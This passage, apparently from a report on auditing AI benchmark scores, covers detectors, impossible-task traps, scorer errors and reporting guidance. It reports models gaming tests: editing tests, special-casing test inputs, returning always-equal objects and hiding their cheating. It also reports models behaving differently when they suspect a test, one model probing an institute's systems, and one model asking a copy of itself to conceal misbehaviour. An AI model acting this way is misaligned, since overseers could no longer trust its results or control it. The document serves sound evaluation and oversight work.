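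To estimate the effect, Stein and colleagues took every trial whose transcript mentioned the file and replaced its result with the result from the next-best entry that used the same model. The pass rate fell to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to 14th. The 10-point difference is a rough estimate because some of the replaced trials may have been legitimate.

The case also shows that it can be hard to tell whether the model or the submitter was responsible. Stein and colleagues say the developer cheated by covertly supplying the answers. According to Terminal-Bench, the agent itself downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in the file. The organisers set those trials to zero but did not say that they had removed the entry.

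On Cybench, Meerkat found 16 unearned successes among 464 successful runs (3.4%), spread over 13 tasks and four models. Stein and colleagues say this is about four times as many as earlier audits had found. The 3.4% isn't directly comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, which is a share of all logs, but it supports CAISI's warning that its own figure was a lower bound.

Searching across transcripts helps most when the evidence is spread out, as when someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. For reward hacking, which usually shows in a single transcript, Meerkat was only slightly better than a judge that reads transcripts one at a time. Its results also vary between searches. On one difficult misuse case, it beat chance in 1 of 10 searches at the lowest reasoning effort and in 5 of 10 at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. So a single search that finds nothing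 is weak evidence that a collection is clean.

### Impossible tasks as traps

An evaluator can also include tasks that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* makes these from two existing coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, so if the instructions imply that a function should return 2, the test checks for 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds a contradictory one, so the function would have to return both 2 and 3.

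The prompt tells the model to follow the instructions rather than the tests, and to stop and report any conflict between them. A model that passes the tests despite a conflict has almost certainly taken a shortcut. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs or returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

The traps need checking too. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the original correct repair and an empty one against the altered tests. They removed any task where either one passed, which was 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

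GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, it passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. The models in the study date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

An evaluator can't subtract these rates from a score on ordinary tasks. A model that cheats on 76% of impossible tasks may solve most ordinary ones honestly, because those can be passed without cheating. The traps show whether a model will take a shortcut under particular instructions, and so how carefully the evaluator should read its other runs. A model that passes none of 50 traps could still have a true cheating rate of about 6%.

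Even a pass on an impossible task isn't always deliberate cheating. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code flexible enough to satisfy unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but other shortcuts still worked.

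### How a detector's errors change a score

Impossible tasks also supply labelled examples of cheating, which are otherwise hard to collect. *ImpossibleBench* used them to test model-based detectors. The detectors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where transcripts are longer and changes affect several files.

The next example uses the best SWE-bench hit rate, 65%, and assumes that the detector also flags 5% of honest successes. Two models each pass 600 of 1,000 runs. Model A passed 540 honestly and 60 by cheating, while Model B passed 594 honestly and 6 by cheating.

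| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned successes flagged | 39 of 60 | 4 of 6 |
| Honest successes flagged | 27 of 540 | 30 of 594 |
| Score without screening | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Score if every flagged run becomes zero | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| Score if only confirmed cases become zero | 56.1% | 59.6% |
| Share of runs with an earned success | 54.0% | 59.4% |

Zeroing every flagged run gives almost the right score for Model A, but only because the 27 false alarms nearly cancel the 21 missed cases. For Model B, the same rule removes 30 honest successes to catch 4 unearned ones, which makes the score almost 3 points too low. Having a person confirm each flag prevents the removal of honest successes, but requires reading 100 transcripts for the two models together. Neither rule recovers the full 5.4-point difference between the models.

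The evaluator can estimate the total number of cases, including missed ones, by dividing the confirmed cases by the hit rate. For Model A, that gives 39 / 0.65 = 60, which brings the score to 54%. This estimate depends on an accurate hit rate, which may differ between models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mainly by editing tests, which is easy to see in a transcript, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. A detector that looks mostly for edited tests would penalise Claude models more than OpenAI's.

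Reading a sample of the unflagged successes is a more direct check. Model A has 534, 21 of which are unearned, so a reviewer who reads 100 at random should find about four unearned successes.

Some evaluators add the detector to the harness as another scorer, so that a run counts as a success only if it passes the original scorer and the detector finds no violation. CAISI suggests this when violations are common and affect many tasks, and suggests finding and discarding them by hand when they are rare. The example supports this advice, since 59% of Model A's flagged runs are real violations, compared with 12% of Model B's. A detector used as a scorer needs the same testing against human labels as any other model judge.

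### What screening can miss

A detector has less evidence if the model doesn't describe what it is doing. The Decoder, a news site, reports that every frontier model UK AISI tested on security tasks tried to cheat, and that the models rarely admitted it or mentioned it in their reasoning. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is therefore a poor test. UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

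Screening only the successes can lower a score but never raise it. If 20 of the 400 failures in the example came from broken tasks that the model had solved, correcting them would add 2 points. METR checks whether its runs had enough tokens to finish, and CAISI also looks for faulty tools and tasks when it reviews transcripts. In one UK AISI evaluation, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

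Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI describes an evaluation in which Apollo, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign of deliberate underperformance. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. A model that suspects a test might avoid shortcuts it would take in ordinary work, so the test transcript would not reveal them.

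This makes falling cheating rates hard to interpret. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may have improved, or they may have learned to avoid detection. METR raised the second possibility in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, writing that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more concerned. OpenAI had already told METR about the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says an ordinary test before release can't distinguish the two explanations, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

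## Reporting the result together with its checks

An evaluation has several defensible scores after these checks, and reporting only one hides how much they differ. Readers can judge the result better if they see the score after each check, the counts it was calculated from and the claim it supports.

### One evaluation, four scores

Suppose an agent attempts 500 software tasks once each. The scorer passes 300 attempts, fails 190 and returns an unreadable grade for 10. Reviewers find that 25 of the passes came from reward hacking. A do-nothing agent passes 50 of the tasks, because the right response to them is to change nothing. The evaluated agent passes 45 of those 50, and none of its hacked or unreadable attempts were on those 50 tasks.

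| Treatment | Passes | Tasks | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the unreadable grades | 300 | 490 | 61.2% | 56.9% to 65.5% |
| Count them as wrong instead | 300 | 500 | 60.0% | 55.7% to 64.3% |
| Also void the hacked passes | 275 | 500 | 55.0% | 50.6% to 59.4% |
| Also drop the 50 do-nothing tasks | 230 | 450 | 51.1% | 46.5% to 55.7% |

The agent legitimately passed 55.0% of the whole benchmark and 51.1% of the tasks that require it to do something. Publishing only the 51.1% would omit its 90% score on the other 50 tasks.

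Separate rows also let readers undo a decision they disagree with. A reader who considers the 25 disputed passes legitimate but agrees with dropping the 50 tasks can calculate 255 out of 450, or 56.7%. If another developer's published score excludes unreadable grades and was not screened, the fair comparison is with 61.2%.

All four rows describe the same attempts, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't make the differences between rows uncertain. Voiding 25 passes out of 500 lowers the score by exactly 5 points. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, not disagreement about the rules.

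### Counting the same false accepts twice

An evaluator who also corrects the score for the scorer's errors, using the formula based on the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, may subtract the hacked passes a second time.

In the example, the agent earned 275 passes, and the other 225 attempts should have failed. If the 25 hacked passes are the scorer's only errors, it wrongly accepted 25 of those 225 attempts, so its specificity is 88.9% and its sensitivity is 100%. Applying the correction to the unscreened score of 60.0% gives 55.0%, the true pass rate. Applying it to the screened score of 55.0% gives 49.4%, which is too low because the formula corrects for the 25 false accepts that screening has already removed.

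The two adjustments overlap if the people who labelled the sample used to measure the error rates marked hacked passes as wrong. In that case, the evaluator should either correct the unscreened score or void the hacked passes, but not both. If the sample contained only ordinary right and wrong answers, the two adjustments address different errors, and both are valid. It is safest to treat the scorer and the screening as one procedure and measure the errors in its final verdicts.

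### Choosing a setting after seeing the results

Evaluators can choose the scorer, the consensus rule and the headline metric. The best score from several such settings is partly luck, as is the best score from many prompts. If five settings would each give 55% on average, and each result has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five results will be 57.3% on average.

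The inflation is smaller when the settings' noise is correlated. Noise that they share raises or lowers all the scores together, so it has no effect on which setting wins. With a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ between settings, the expected inflation is

σ × √(1 − ρ) × e

where e is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, or 1.16 for five. For a σ of 2 points, this gives the following.

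| Settings tried | Independent | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Choosing the most favourable of several scoring settings can change the score substantially, because real settings are rarely equally lenient. If they were, luck alone may add only about a point, since settings applied to the same saved outputs usually have strongly correlated noise. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and gave them to one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the prompt, the harmful rate for the same DeepSeek V3 replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, with an average of about 26%. A developer who reported only the lowest figure would show roughly half the average rate. The rate for GPT-4.1 varied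 by only 2.1 points, so sensitivity to the prompt has to be measured for each model. Zhang had no human labels and could not determine which prompt was most accurate.

A judge's leniency can shift even when its accuracy is good. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared judge designs on 600 question-and-answer pairs. The designs rarely affected accuracy, but more detailed prompts made judges up to 28.9 points less lenient, and switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

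Selection also inflates the top score on a leaderboard, even if every developer reports honestly. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks, ranking the models on each set, and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, where two entries led with 79.2%, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen of the 173 entries scored too close to the leaders to be distinguished from them.

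Developers can add to this by entering several versions and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also entered two copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The gap was within the margin of error, but a developer allowed to publish only the better score would have gained four places.

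### Fixing the rule or showing every setting

The simplest remedy is to choose the scorer, the consensus rule, the treatment of missing grades and the headline metric before the run. According to UK AISI, an evaluator using Inspect can name the headline metric in the task's code, and the log records the choice and the resulting number. If the name doesn't match any result, Inspect logs a warning and uses its default instead, so the evaluator should check which metric it used. The log doesn't prove that the evaluator made the choice before seeing any results. A dated plan shared with someone outside the team is better evidence of that.

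If several settings are reasonable, the evaluator can run them all and publish every result. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) recommends choosing a few alternatives in advance and running each one twice, to separate the effect of the setting from ordinary variation. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini under eight sets of instructions, on a scale where 50 means a tie. The four sets that required reasoning before the verdict gave scores of 53.0 to 53.9, which put GPT-4.1 mini slightly ahead. The four that required only a verdict gave 49.4 to 49.9, which is about a tie. A claim that either model is better would therefore depend on the instructions.

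Across three runs of the same standard setup, GPT-4.1 mini's score varied by only about a point, but it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models. A developer could have published the 7th-place result without changing the setup.

Evaluators who need to tune a prompt or a judge can use one set of tasks for tuning and another for the reported results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 500 tasks, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score. At a score of 55%, the confidence interval widens from about 4 points either side with all 500 tasks to between 8 and 10. Evaluators who have little to tune can keep more tasks for the final score.

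In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make fuller use of the reserved items. After tuning, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of candidate settings and splits the reserved items in two many times. In each split, the evaluator uses one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to compute the score. The final figure is the average over all the splits, and it estimates the score of a weighted mix of the shortlisted settings rather than the single best one.

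### What current guidance asks for

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to begin by stating whether their test compares systems, estimates the most a model can do, or measures how well safeguards resist attack. OpenAI says the report should also describe the tasks, the model and its settings, the scaffold, the safeguards and the budget. It should explain how the evaluators looked for reward hacking and other distortions, and how confirmed cases changed the score, as METR did when it adjusted its estimate for GPT-5.4.

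A higher token budget can reveal more ability. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. In such cases the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. When agents can try repeatedly, OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $400 on average, which may be cheap for a determined attacker.

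OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models. In its playbook, it asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent, and offers Codex's command-line version as an example of a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. A scaffold built by OpenAI may suit its own models better than competitors' models. OpenAI also allows evaluators to leave out details for security or confidentiality reasons. But its advice to draw out a model's best performance can make its models look more dangerous, which does not obviously help the company. Most of the list is sensible regardless of who wrote it, but evaluators should choose the scaffold for a comparison themselves.

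The playbook's list of details to report doesn't mention confidence intervals or the scorer's error rates, but the International Network's best-practice document from July 2026 covers both. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and its document builds on NIST's draft guide. It recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, check model judges against human grades on a representative sample, and state the metric and the rule for combining attempts. They should also record any settings they tried and discarded, which would show readers whether a score was the best of five. The document treats preregistration as best practice, with the team writing and approving the experiments and a draft report before it begins work with the model.

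The document focuses on automated tests of models. It does not cover tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow it closely and still draw too strong a conclusion.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute asks for confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the interval runs from 74% to 89%. The institute also asks evaluators to disclose how far people audited automated grades, and any relationship with the model's developer.

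The Canadian guidance reasonably warns against reading much into a small difference when two models' intervals overlap, but overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal. Suppose two agents attempt the same 500 tasks and honestly pass 275 and 290, so their intervals overlap heavily. If the second agent passed 25 tasks that the first failed, and the first passed only 10 that the second failed, the 3-point difference has an interval of about 0.7 to 5.3 points, which excludes zero. Evaluators who compare models on the same tasks should therefore report the interval for the difference.

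Published papers have fallen well short of this guidance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and usually only one expert reviewed each paper in full. Practice may also have improved since 2024.

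Publishing transcripts lets others find problems that the evaluators missed. CAISI notes that the public logs for SWE-bench let outsiders measure the effect of the project-history loophole after someone discovered it. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which CAISI had allowed. Some material is too dangerous to publish, such as working attacks on safeguards or questions about weapons. The Canadian institute suggests sharing those details only with trusted bodies and describing to the public how the evaluators built and checked the test.

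For the 500-task example, a short public statement could read as follows.

> The agent passed 275 of 500 tasks without reward hacking (55.0%, 95% interval 50.6% to 59.4%), with one attempt per task. This measure, which the evaluators chose before the run, counts 10 unreadable grades and 25 reward-hacked passes as failures. With the hacked passes included, the score is 60.0%. A do-nothing agent scores 10.0%, and the evaluated agent scores 51.1% on the 450 tasks that the do-nothing agent fails. In a human-labelled sample without hacked runs, the scorer accepted 4 of 100 wrong answers and rejected 3 of 100 correct ones. Correcting for those errors would change the 55.0% to 54.8%.

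### How much checking is worth the cost

Some of these checks take almost no time, while others take longer than the evaluation itself. The estimates below assume that a person needs ten minutes to read a transcript or label an output.

| Check | Cost for the 500 tasks | Quick internal test | Public safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count unreadable grades | Almost nothing | Always | Always, with a person grading them |
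| Run null baselines | One cheap run each | Once per benchmark | On the exact version tested |
| Read passing transcripts | 50 hours for all 300 | About 20 | All flagged ones and a sample of the rest |
| Measure the scorer's errors | 33 hours for 200 labels | When the scorer is new | Always |
| Repeat each task five times | Four more full runs | When the expected difference is small | Usually |
| Attack the scorer | Often several days | Look up known loopholes | Before the run |

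UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's AI evaluation institute recommends asking which results would change the next decision, and starting with light tests. Suppose a team compares two prompts on the 500 tasks and the new one leads by 12 points. Even if all 25 hacked passes belonged to the new prompt, its lead would be 7 points, so the team can adopt it without reading 300 transcripts. If the lead were 3 points, the hacked passes could reverse the result. A random sample of 20 passes would take a little over three hours to read and have about an 83% chance of including at least one of the 25, enough to show whether a fuller search is worthwhile.

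A public safety claim justifies more work because other people will rely on it and usually can't repeat the test. Suppose the 500 tasks measure a dangerous ability, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more. Voiding the hacked passes gives 55.0%, but this assumes that the model could not have solved any of those 25 tasks honestly and that the 10 unreadable outputs were wrong. If it could have solved all 25 and the 10 outputs were correct, the score would be 62.0%. Evaluators could test both assumptions by closing the loophole, rerunning the 25 tasks and having a person grade the 10 outputs. This takes far less work than repeating the whole evaluation, and it could decide whether the model needs the safeguards.
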